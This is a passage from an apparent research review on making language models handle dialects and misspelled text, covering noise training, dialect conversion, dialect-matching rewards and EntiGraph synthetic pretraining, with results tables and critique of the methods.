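| None | 39.5 | 46.7 | 59.6 | 48.6 |
| Clean text | 41.4 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| BPE dropout | 40.8 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| Token replacement | 41.4 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 51.4 |
| Sound changes | 43.1 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 51.3 |
| Character noise | 45.2 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 52.9 |

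Training on text with character noise raised the overall average by 4.3 points, while training on clean text raised it by 2.8. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from the additional text in the language rather than the noise. Clean text explains about a third of the gain in German, four fifths in Italian and all of it in Arabic.

This pattern fits how the dialects differ from their standards. The German dialects in these tests differ largely in spelling, and character noise resembles those differences. Arabic dialects differ more in vocabulary and word forms, and misspelling a standard word does not teach a model a different word.

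The gains in average slot-filling scores are also less useful than they look, because all five kinds of training introduced more labelling errors than they corrected. The score gives rare types of label as much weight as common ones, so it can rise while the total number of errors grows.

Srivastava and Chiang repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2 7B, which had been trained on much more multilingual text than Llama 2. Over six German and Arabic tasks, its dialect scores averaged 60.3 before training, 57.9 after training on clean text and 62.7 after training with character noise. Much of the drop with clean text came from the task of finding names in Arabic, where the score fell from 66.4 to 53.6. Without that task, clean text made almost no difference and noise added 2.9 points. The two-thirds figure therefore applies only to Llama 2. A model already trained on a lot of text in a language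 may gain little from more ordinary text but still improve with noise. The evidence for this is weaker because the researchers trained each version of Qwen2 only once, compared with three times for Llama 2.

### Similar vectors or better predictions

To find out why training helped, the researchers measured two changes in the model. One was how well it predicted text, in bits per character:

bits per character = −(1/C) Σ log₂ p

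C is the number of characters and p is the probability the model gave each token, so a lower figure means better prediction. The other was the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for a sentence in the standard and in dialect. In German, the changes were as follows:

| Training text | Bits per character, dialect | Similarity of standard and dialect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.783 |
| Clean text | 3.3 | 0.852 |
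| BPE dropout | 3.7 | 0.824 |
| Token replacement | 3.6 | 0.871 |
| Sound changes | 3.3 | 0.878 |
| Character noise | 3.2 | 0.902 |

Srivastava and Chiang conclude that the alterations work in different ways. With character noise, dialects whose vectors moved closer to the standard tended to gain more accuracy (correlation 0.81), while better prediction was unrelated to accuracy (0.01). With clean text, BPE dropout and token replacement, accuracy was weakly correlated with better prediction (about 0.4).

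The evidence for two separate mechanisms is weak. BPE dropout and token replacement did not improve the prediction of German or Italian dialect text, so better prediction cannot explain their gains in those languages. The 0.81 correlation appears to rest on only eleven varieties, seven of them Arabic. The similarity for Arabic was already 0.989 before training and could hardly rise, while the similarity for German could rise much more. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between German and Arabic. It is also unsurprising that closer vectors help a classifier that has only seen vectors for standard text.

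### Training on noise without damaging the model

Srivastava and Chiang took their noise recipe from *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2025). Kojima and colleagues found that ordinary next-token training on noisy text can make a model far less accurate. They tested Llama 3 8B on sorting news into four topics, with real misspellings in about half of the words. This training lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 8.6%, and BPE dropout lowered it to 7.2%. Training on clean text also lowered it, to 71.8%, which the researchers attribute to unstable training with small batches.

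Random guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped answering with the names of the topics. A classifier that reads a model's vectors could miss this failure. The model trained with character noise in the dialect experiment probably didn't fail this way, because it became better at predicting ordinary German. But without a test of its replies, it is unclear whether it also learned to misspell.

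Kojima and colleagues avoided the damage with two changes. They excluded misspelled words from the prediction targets, so the model doesn't learn to write them. For the remaining words, the trained model has to match the probabilities that the original model gives after the clean text:

loss = −Σ P_original(v | clean text) × log P_trained(v | noisy text)

The sum covers every possible next token v at each correctly spelled word. In one example, the noise turns "Timing will be continued" into "Timgni wfill be continued". The trained model learns to predict "be" after "Timgni wfill" as confidently as the original model does after "Timing will".

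This raised accuracy on the misspelled news from 77.6% to 80.7%, and on clean news from 83.3% to 83.8%. Excluding the misspelled words without matching the original model's probabilities gave only 48.5% on the misspelled news, so the matching is essential. The improvement must come from the noise and not from training on more text, because on clean text the model would already match its target and have nothing to learn.

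The benefit shrinks as models get better. When asked to correct typos collected from the software site GitHub, Pythia 2.8B produced exactly the right text 41.7% of the time before training and 60.5% after. Llama 3 8B improved only from 82.9% to 84.0%. Kojima and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned many typos from the web. They did not test dialects or any model above 8 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues also found that noisy fine-tuning had mixed results at low noise rates.

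### Artificial dialects for translation

In the Llama 2 experiment, sound changes did no better overall than clean text. Bafna and colleagues found the opposite for translation into English. Their program creates artificial dialects by changing sounds, word endings and function words such as "with" and "the", and applies the same changes throughout each one. For example, it turns the Italian "accetta con riluttanza" ("accepts with reluctance") into "acceddu gen riluttanza".

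They fine-tuned the translation system M2M-100 and the language model Aya 23 8B on 100,000 sentence pairs for one major language in each of six families. They then tested both models on 49 related languages and dialects. The table gives the average BLEU score for varieties that the models translated poorly at first.

| Fine-tuning text | M2M-100 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| Clean text | 11.1 | 14.1 |
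| Random changes | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Artificial dialects | 14.8 | 17.2 |

Here, more text in the major language contributed almost nothing, and the changes helped only when they resembled real dialects. The results may differ because translation requires the model to recognise nearly every word, whereas a classifier can often identify a request from one or two. The random changes also differed in that Bafna and colleagues replaced whole words as well as letters, while the character noise in the Llama 2 experiment made small edits that usually left a word recognisable.

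The gains were very uneven. M2M-100 gained 11.5 points on the Romance varieties but only 1.0 on Arabic dialects. Arabic spelling often doesn't show differences in pronunciation, and the Arabic test sentences were unusually close to standard Arabic. Many of the improved translations are still too poor to use.

### Correcting the spelling first

A developer can repair the input instead of training the model. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) compared several remedies for altered instructions on classification tasks and found that having the model clean up the instruction before following it worked best on average. *QE-RAG* (2025) reports gains on mistyped questions to a system that looks up documents, from correcting the question using retrieved text and from training the search program to tolerate typos.

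Correction fails most often on rare but correct words. According to *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), spell-checkers often flag "agentic", a recent term for AI systems that act on their own. Language models can make similar mistakes because they favour common wording. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey, describes a model that changed "graduation party" to "birthday party". The resulting sentence is fluent but has the wrong meaning, and it contains no sign of the error for the next model to detect.

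Work on speech transcripts shows that names are especially vulnerable. In *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech* (2025), a simple program that replaced names with similar-sounding ones changed the name of the anthropologist Margaret Mead to "margaret mit". A language model that also considered the context got the name right. *RECOVER* (2026) tested GPT-4o on transcripts of company earnings calls. Plain correction lowered the error rate for names and similar terms from 15.9% to 14.1%, but raised the error rate for all words from 12.3% to 12.8%. A more constrained method lowered the rate for names and similar terms to 11.4%, but still raised the rate for all words slightly, to 12.5%.

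### Converting dialect to the standard

Translating dialect into the standard language is the equivalent of correcting misspellings. Ta and colleagues trained models to do this for Vietnamese, using 13,657 sentence pairs based on Facebook comments from all 63 provinces. Native speakers removed typos and abbreviations from each comment, then wrote the standard version.

Converting the text before a small sentiment model classified it raised the model's accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% on 1,603 sentences. The conversion corrected 265 wrong labels and introduced 80 new errors. On positive comments, it introduced more errors (28) than it corrected (12). The labels used to measure accuracy came from two language models, which may themselves have misinterpreted some of the dialect.

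Conversion also helped all six translation systems tested on 600 sentences. The share of acceptable English translations rose from 11.3% to 22.3% for Microsoft's translator and from 61.8% to 67.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the six. For Gemini, 78 translations improved but 47 became worse.

Ta and colleagues examined all 252 cases in which a translation became unacceptable after conversion. They attributed 44 to the conversion, which had changed the meaning. In another 118, the translation system failed on a correct standard sentence, and in the remaining 90, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had graded equally good translations differently. They did not examine the 583 improvements in the same way, but inconsistent grading probably produced some of those too.

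Some conversions kept the basic meaning but lost the original tone or replaced a specialised term with a common one. Tran and colleagues add that good results after conversion do not show that a model can handle dialect, because the model receives only the converted text.

Replacing only some of the words may be safer. Bafna and colleagues used word lists to swap dialect words for standard ones before translation, without training the model further. M2M-100 had translated a Javanese phrase meaning "like some other experts" as "rich a handful of other experts", because "kaya" means "like" in Javanese but "rich" in Indonesian. Replacing "kaya" with the Indonesian "seperti" fixed the translation.

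Swapping function words raised M2M-100's average by 4.3 BLEU points, and by 12.0 for Indic varieties such as Maithili. Swapping only nouns, verbs and other content words added 0.5 points for M2M-100 and lowered Aya's score by 1.9, probably because the right replacement depends more on context. Swaps also hurt translation when the model already handled the variety well. In a sample of the automatically made word lists, only about 57% of the function words had the right translation, so better lists might help more.

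### Restricting the answer

Some methods restrict the model's answer without changing the question. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of allowed answers, such as the letters A to E. At each step, the program subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token not on the list. It adds up the results over several steps and picks the token with the highest total.

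Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.3 at one step. A penalty of 0.5 lowers "The" to 0.1, so the program picks "B".

The noise in this study was mainly irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". On a set of common-sense questions, this noise lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 62.1% to 34.3% and Gemma 3 1B's from 43.0% to zero. Combining the method with a prompt that listed the permitted answers raised Llama's score to 56.1% and Gemma's to just over 40%.

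A model guessing among five letters would score about 20%. Gemma scored zero, so it must have stopped answering in the required form. The method corrects only the form of the answer. It might have recovered some of the losses on ReDial that seemed to come from badly formed answers, but it cannot help a model that misinterprets a dialect word and chooses the wrong letter as a result. It also needs a short list of possible answers, so it cannot be used for translation, advice or conversation.

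### Synthetic dialect for speech models

Dialect data is even scarcer for speech models, because they need recordings. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) used a language model to rewrite standard sentences in dialect and a standard-language synthetic voice to read the results aloud. They added this speech to the training data of models that translate speech into English, then tested them on real dialect recordings.

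As a control, they added the same amount of synthetic speech in the standard language. They also trained versions that transcribe the speech, either as spoken or in the standard language, before translating it. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Added speech and output | Japanese | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| Standard | 25.4 | 31.6 | 11.7 |
| Dialect | 26.2 | 32.5 | 11.7 |
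| Dialect, transcribing first | 27.7 | 29.8 | 16.3 |
| Dialect, writing the standard first | 28.3 | 30.7 | 16.4 |

As with Llama 2, much of the gain came from having more data, whether or not it was in dialect. Synthetic standard speech accounted for 9.2 of the 10.1 points gained in German, which had by far the smallest set of real recordings, and for 1.2 of the 2.0 points in Japanese. The dialect wording added about a point in both languages and nothing in Chinese.

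Writing the standard version before translating helped in Japanese and Chinese. In Chinese, plain transcription helped almost as much, so most of the benefit there came from writing the sentence down rather than standardizing it. In German, both intermediate steps lowered the score. Mitsumori and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the written version carried over into the translation.

The models still failed on dialect words missing from the synthetic data, such as a Kanazawa verb for picking things up, and on words pronounced differently from standard Japanese. The synthetic voice reads dialect sentences with a standard accent, so the training audio lacks the dialect's own pronunciation. When a Tsugaru speaker said that a red smartphone might be nice too, the model translated it as "Maybe it's okay if it's an iPhone."

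## Training on real dialect text: understanding against writing

Artificial misspellings are a substitute for dialect text, but some varieties of English have enough real text to train on. Real text might also teach a model to write in those varieties. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer in northern England who reports a late parcel and adds that "summat were up wi' the courier". A current model understands the complaint but normally answers in standard, mostly American English.

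Earlier methods dealt only with understanding dialect. TADA and HyperLoRA, both from 2023, add adapters to an existing model to improve how it handles dialect input. LoRDD (2025) uses a low-rank adapter for a single task, predicting the target word in conversations from a word game. Painter and colleagues adapted models in several stages and examined both how well the models understood dialect and how they wrote.

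### From dialect text to a dialect reward

The researchers first continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English (ICE), covering 18 varieties from Australia to Uganda. Much of this text is formal, such as court proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts.

The next step was supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply. In the broad version of the experiment, the preferred replies stayed in Standard English. In the targeted version, the rule-based program Multi-VALUE rewrote them in Australian, Indian or Northern British English, and a separate model was fine-tuned on each variety.

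The last stage used one of three preference methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one, here the dialect rewrite, more likely relative to the rejected one, here the standard original. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to each prompt, in this case four, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) does the same but weights each reply as a whole instead of token by token.

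GRPO and GSPO need a score for each reply, called the reward:

reward = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × COMET + 0.1 × cosine similarity

dialect score = ln(1 + Σ p)

COMET and cosine similarity measure whether the reply keeps the meaning of the preferred reply in the dataset. Each p is a detector's estimate of the probability that the reply contains a particular dialect feature, such as "he were thirsty". The detector covers 135 features from the atlas behind Multi-VALUE. The broad version counts all of them, while the targeted version counts 20 for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English.

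This formula can score a reply with many doubtful features above one with a few clear ones. A reply with two unmistakable features gets a dialect score of ln 3, or 1.10. A reply in which the detector gives each of 30 features a probability of 0.1 gets ln 4, or 1.39, although it may contain nothing that a speaker would recognise as dialect. The detector was also trained on sentences rewritten by Multi-VALUE, so it detects the program's version of a dialect, which may differ from what speakers write.

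### Gains and losses by stage

The next table shows the broad version. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests in Standard English, VALUE is the same set converted by rules into African American English, and BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model and test | Before | ICE text | Fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
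| Qwen, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen, BBH | 70.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama, BBH | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemma, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 43.4 |
| Gemma, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
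| Gemma, BBH | 48.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 45.5 |

Training on real dialect text lowered every score in the table. Qwen's VALUE score then rose by 15.3 points during fine-tuning, to well above its starting level, but its reasoning score recovered only with preference training. DPO on dialect rewrites does not teach reasoning, so the 20-point recovery suggests that Qwen could still reason but had stopped answering in the form the test expected. Painter and colleagues do not establish the cause, and the recovery was much smaller in Gemma and Llama. GRPO lowered Llama's reasoning score by 15 points.

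After fine-tuning, Gemma scored lower on six of the study's seven tests, and its score for telling British from American English fell from 59.4 to 26.4. The researchers had started from an instruction-tuned Gemma because the base version did poorly, and continued pretraining may have undone some of that tuning. The gap between Gemma's GLUE and VALUE scores narrowed from 10.0 to 7.1 points only because its score in Standard English fell further than its score in dialect, so the narrower gap doesn't show greater robustness.

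Qwen's gain on VALUE is also hard to interpret. VALUE tests African American English, which is not among the 18 varieties in the training text or the three target varieties. After fine-tuning, Qwen scored higher on VALUE than on GLUE. Better understanding of dialect could close the gap between the two scores, but it shouldn't make dialect easier than Standard English, so something else probably contributed.

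### The missing control

The study did not include a control model given the same amount of further training on standard text. In the Llama 2 experiment with artificial misspellings, further training on standard text alone produced about two thirds of the gain. Without that control, this study can't separate the effect of the dialect text from the effect of further training.

The control would show whether the early losses came from the dialect text or from more training on a small collection. Painter and colleagues list 64,000 training steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts passages, as is usual, the models were trained on the same 20 million tokens hundreds of times, which could cause forgetting regardless of what the text contained.

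It would also show whether Qwen's later gain on VALUE depended on dialect text. The fine-tuning that produced the gain used only Standard English replies. In the targeted version, where the replies were in dialect, Qwen's VALUE score averaged 55.7 over the three varieties, slightly below its starting score. Llama and Gemma scored about 3 and 6 points higher with dialect replies than with standard ones. The two versions also differed in their training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of dialect. A further control with fine-tuning but no ICE text would help too.

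### Two gaps between scores and writing

To test writing, the researchers gave versions of Llama 25 casual prompts, such as a request for a good breakfast. Two native or near-native speakers of each variety, six people in all, each made 100 judgements about which reply sounded more like their variety. Leaving out ties, they chose the model fine-tuned on dialect over ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 87% of the time for Northern British English, 84% for Indian English and 48% for Australian English. They chose targeted GRPO over broad GRPO 85%, 71% and 34% of the time for the same varieties.

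In the targeted version, preference training had little consistent effect on most test scores. Painter and colleagues call this mismatch between test scores and writing a robustness–generation gap, and conclude that benchmarks alone are a poor measure of what preference training does. This is correct but unsurprising, since tests such as GLUE measure how well a model labels text, not how it writes.

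The second gap is between the reward and how dialectal the replies seemed to judges. GRPO raised the dialect score most, but neither the speakers nor a judging model, Phi-4, consistently rated its replies as more dialectal than those of the fine-tuned model it started from. When asked to pick the most dialectal reply from DPO, GRPO and GSPO, the speakers chose DPO in 52% of judgements for Northern British English and 50% for Indian English. For Australian English, they chose GSPO in 36%, just above the one third expected by chance.

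The speakers' choices are weak evidence by themselves because the two raters for each variety often disagreed. The Indian English raters picked the same reply for only 3 of the 25 prompts, less often than they would have on average by choosing at random.

A separate count of dialect markers also supports the conclusion. The researchers did not use the reward's detector for this count, and instead wrote rules to find words such as "arvo" (afternoon) and "nowt" (nothing), regional spellings and some grammatical features. Each cell below gives the reward's dialect score, then the number of these markers per 1,000 tokens, averaged over the three targeted varieties.

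| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.54 / 1.51 | 1.55 / 2.34 | 1.57 / 2.36 |
| DPO | 1.47 / 1.77 | 1.50 / 2.32 | 1.50 / 1.79 |
| GRPO | 1.60 / 1.24 | 1.59 / 0.87 | 1.63 / 1.69 |
| GSPO | 1.55 / 1.50 | 1.56 / 1.40 | 1.62 / 1.44 |

In all three models, GRPO has the highest dialect score but fewer markers than fine-tuning alone. A dialect score of 1.60 means the detector's probabilities add up to about four features per reply. The rules found at least one marker in only 38% of the Indian, 10% of the Northern British and 3% of the Australian replies. The rules are strict and miss some features, but the contrast suggests that much of the reward came from small probabilities spread over many features. GRPO also raised the dialect score very little, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the reward were strongly optimised.

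The replies can mix registers awkwardly. One Northern British reply recommends advice that helps people "make decisions that align with me core values". The possessive "me" is a real dialect feature, but the rest of the sentence is corporate English.

Informal text might be a better source than ICE. In *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language*, Foo, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on about 1.4 million real Singlish messages. They scored authenticity by how hard it was for a classifier to tell generated messages from real ones, with 1 meaning it could not tell them apart. With the best of four prompts for each model, Qwen improved from 0.337 to 0.673, but Mistral fell from 0.523 to 0.437. With the plainest prompt, both improved, Qwen from 0.168 to 0.668 and Mistral from 0.367 to 0.437. Fine-tuning apparently made Mistral respond worse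 to elaborate prompts, but may not have made its Singlish worse in general. The tuned Qwen still made mistakes, such as writing "Naa lah" where a Singaporean would say "No lah".

### Which features belong in a reply

Part of the problem with DiaLLM's reward may be that it treats everything speakers say as suitable for a model to write. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) separates understanding a dialect from writing in it. A model needs to understand that a British customer who orders "red pants" wants underwear, but that doesn't mean it should imitate the customer's grammar.

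Native speakers, linguists where possible, rated grammatical features from the atlas for nine national varieties of English. They judged that models should avoid up to 90% of the features, depending on the variety. All of them ruled out "like" as a filler, for example, though they considered it common in speech. DiaLLM's reward for Australian English includes a very similar use of "like".

Oh and colleagues then generated dialogues with two sets of rules, one for how users write and one for how a model should reply. Speakers of six varieties preferred replies with restrained dialect in 81% of comparisons and replies with fuller dialect in 4%. These speakers chose the reply they would want from a model, whereas the DiaLLM raters chose the one that sounded more dialectal, so the two groups can easily prefer different replies.

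The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the generated dialogues for two tasks, identifying the variety and choosing the reply written in the right variety. On one-turn dialogues, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 90%. The test dialogues were built around different words from the training dialogues but came from the same generator, so the models may have learned patterns specific to that generator.

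Real text is a better test. On passages from ICE in six of the varieties, Qwen's accuracy at identifying the variety rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. The training therefore helped with real English, but the gain was only about a third as large. Ordinary text would probably be harder, because the researchers removed passages without dialect markers. The reply task doesn't test writing either, since the model only picks from finished replies.

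Training models to identify a language variety lowered their accuracy at choosing replies in it by an average of 10.6 points. Training on choosing replies, however, raised Qwen's accuracy at identifying the variety of one-turn dialogues by 16 to 20 points.

De Timmerman and colleagues found a similar split in conversational African American English. They asked models to detect five grammatical features in 100 interview excerpts and measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 with reasoning on and 0.69 with it off. When asked to write the next turn of the conversation, it used one of the features in 5.0% of its turns with reasoning on and 7.1% with it off. The figure was 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the speakers' own next turns.

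The human figure is imprecise because it comes from 100 turns, compared with 5,000 for each model setting. The prompts also included a Standard English summary of what the speaker would say next, which may have drawn the models towards standard wording. Even so, the model that was best at detecting dialect wrote the least of it, so recognising dialect better evidently does not lead a model to use it more.

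### How training standardises replies

Models can usually write some dialect when asked, which suggests that they learned in training to reply in standard English by default. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that all six models tested favoured standard English continuations of African American English text. Adding a "dialect direction" to the models' internal vectors changed this preference more than prompting or LoRA fine-tuning did.

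To find where the habit arises, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten series of open models through their training stages. They wrote 287 requests in Standard English and used rules to rewrite each in six varieties. They then compared the replies by a convergence ratio:

convergence = (dialect in replies to dialect requests − dialect in replies to standard requests) / (dialect in dialect requests − dialect in standard requests)

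The ratio, which excludes phrases copied from the request, is 1 when the replies differ as much as the requests do and 0 when the replies do not differ. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B's ratio fell from 0.171 before fine-tuning to 0.120 after it, then to 0.058 after DPO. For African American English, the base model reached only 0.022 even when continuing a user's text, and fine-tuning reduced this to almost zero. When asked to reply in African American English, the finished model used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in real text.

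Commercial chatbots matched some varieties and not others. Kou and colleagues gave each of them 100 requests in October 2026:

| Chatbot | British spelling | African American English | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
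| Kimi K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

The African American English figures count only five features, because the detectors for others, such as leaving out "is", were unreliable.

Kou and colleagues also measured how each training step changed the probability of two replies that differed only in dialect. After they adjusted for how likely each reply was beforehand, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. They connect this with social prestige but acknowledge that they compared spelling with grammar and vocabulary, which models may treat differently regardless of prestige. They added this analysis after registering their plans, and their registered analysis gave a clear result in only two series.

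They then tried to teach models to match the user. One-sided training pairs simply prefer a dialect reply to a standard one. Calibrated accommodation pairs (CAP) also teach the model to prefer a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message to one full of it, and to answer Standard English in Standard English. Unlike DiaLLM, this experiment has a control with the same number of pairs in Standard English. The results for OLMo 2 1B were as follows, with convergence measured on features absent from the training pairs:

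| Training pairs | Convergence | Dialect features per 100 words in replies to Standard English | Singlish features relative to the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One-sided | 0.045 | 0.57 | 2.59 |
| CAP | 0.176 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

CAP made the model adapt without imposing dialect on other users. For African American English, however, the model's replies contained only 17% as many of the trained features as the user's messages. CAP met two of the five criteria set in advance. On the larger Qwen3 8B, it raised convergence by only 0.017, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154, so the method has yet to work well beyond one very small model.

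### Whether to reply in dialect unasked

De Timmerman and colleagues argue that a model should adapt to context without being told to. If speakers must ask for replies in their variety, the burden of getting equal treatment falls on people whom these systems already disadvantage. Painter and colleagues argue only that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, even if many don't want one.

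Having models write in dialect can make their responses worse. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, which found that asking a model to imitate a user's variety increased stereotyping and reduced comprehension. They also cite *Finding A Voice* (2025), in which speakers of African American English rated text chatbots lower the more dialect the chatbots used. The chatbots with the most dialect averaged more than three respellings per turn to imitate pronunciation, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of that spelling. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found mixed reactions to assistants that used African American English or queer slang, and some participants expected Standard English from an assistant.

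The most direct evidence on what speakers want comes from *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven situations. For each one, participants could choose always Standard English, always African American English, automatic matching, a switch they controlled, or no preference. Most favoured either Standard English or the switch. They preferred Standard English for email, and were more open to automatic matching when a program completes their text messages, which are sent as their own words.

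Poor imitation does not fully explain this caution. In a separate test, 228 Black Americans judged dialect written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which had been given real examples. They rated it about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not find it mocking. The survey asked about imagined situations, so preferences might change with use, but it supports letting users choose rather than automatically matching everyone's dialect.

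A saved setting could reduce the burden that worries De Timmerman and colleagues, because a speaker would have to ask only once. The model would also have to follow the setting. When users wrote in dialect but asked for an answer in Standard English, the CAP-trained model's replies still contained 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, while the control's replies contained none.

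## Teaching a model a small set of documents: the EntiGraph experiment

Language models learn a fact poorly from one or two statements of it, so training a model on the service manual may not be enough for it to answer the technician's question about a freezer's defrost cycle.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues reported that models struggle with facts that are rare in their training text. The same year, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" struggles to learn that B is A. For example, a model trained on a manual that lists fault code E7 as a blocked drain might still be unable to name the code for a blocked drain.

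Newer models have the same weakness. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles that contain the answers to 3,449 obscure questions. Repeated training raised the model's accuracy from 7.4% to only 15.9%, although it scored 65.9% with the right article in the prompt.

Restating the facts in many ways works much better. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new texts based on each of 200 short Wikipedia passages. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on these texts and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages. It answered 31.3% correctly before training, 58.2% after training on five texts per passage, 70.7% with 27, and 91.3% with about 3,200.

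### How EntiGraph expands a document

Synthetic continued pretraining uses a language model to turn a small collection of documents into a much larger one, then continues training a model on the result. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* on 265 articles and short books, mostly about 5,000 tokens long. They call their method for writing the larger collection EntiGraph.

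EntiGraph first prompts GPT-4 to list the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. For a magazine article about American dentistry, the list includes "dentist", "checkups", "fluoride" and "enamel". A second prompt gives GPT-4 the whole article and two or three of these entities, and instructs it to write about how they are related in the article. A text about fluoride and enamel and another about fluoride and dentists will both restate the article's claims about fluoride, but in different contexts.

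The number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of entities, n:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and one with 40 entities has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Yang and colleagues used every pair but only some of the triples. Asking for another paraphrase, by contrast, gives the generating model no new topic, so later paraphrases tend to repeat earlier ones.

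The original collection had 1.3 million tokens and the EntiGraph text had 455 million, about 350 times as many. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B for two passes over the EntiGraph text. To limit forgetting, they gave each training batch a 10% chance of coming from general web text. The training took about 41 hours on eight H100 processors.

### What the model learned

The collection comes from QuALITY, a reading test with four-choice questions about each document. Yang and colleagues added the title and author to all 4,609 questions, because "What does the author think?" makes no sense without them. The models then answered without access to the documents:

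| Model | Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original documents | 38.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |

Guessing would score 25%, so training on EntiGraph text more than doubled Llama's margin over guessing. Training on the original documents slightly lowered its score. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on a narrow collection damaged the model's general English, and that the documents stated each fact in too few ways.

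Paraphrasing the documents helped, but less than EntiGraph did. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the documents repeatedly using three prompts for different levels of difficulty. They stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was clearly lower than with EntiGraph and rising more slowly. They did not test whether paraphrases would match EntiGraph at 455 million tokens.

The paraphrases may have done worse because they keep each document's order and emphasis, while EntiGraph brings together details from different parts of a document. Closer copying does not explain the difference, since about 21% of the pairs of neighbouring tokens in the paraphrases also appeared in the source documents, compared with 23% for EntiGraph.

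That advantage should matter most when questions require connecting distant parts of a text. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues found that paraphrases alone raised accuracy to 86.9% on questions about short Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a phrase from the text. This was not far below the 91.3% for their best method.

Yang and colleagues also tried training on questions and answers, which resemble the test and raised accuracy faster than EntiGraph text did. Tang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B scored 53.0% after training on 27 million tokens of them. But GPT-4 had to process a whole document to write a few short questions, so generating 28 million tokens cost more than $5,000 at 2024 prices.

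EntiGraph helped with more than multiple-choice questions. After instruction tuning, the EntiGraph model could summarise an article from its title and author alone. The researchers asked for summaries of different lengths and used GPT-4 to check the claims in them. In longer summaries, the EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only a few more false claims, while the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims.

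The researchers also expanded a second collection, 15 lecture transcripts from online courses, from 124,000 tokens to 32 million. EntiGraph raised accuracy on exam questions for this collection from 48.3% to 53.9%.

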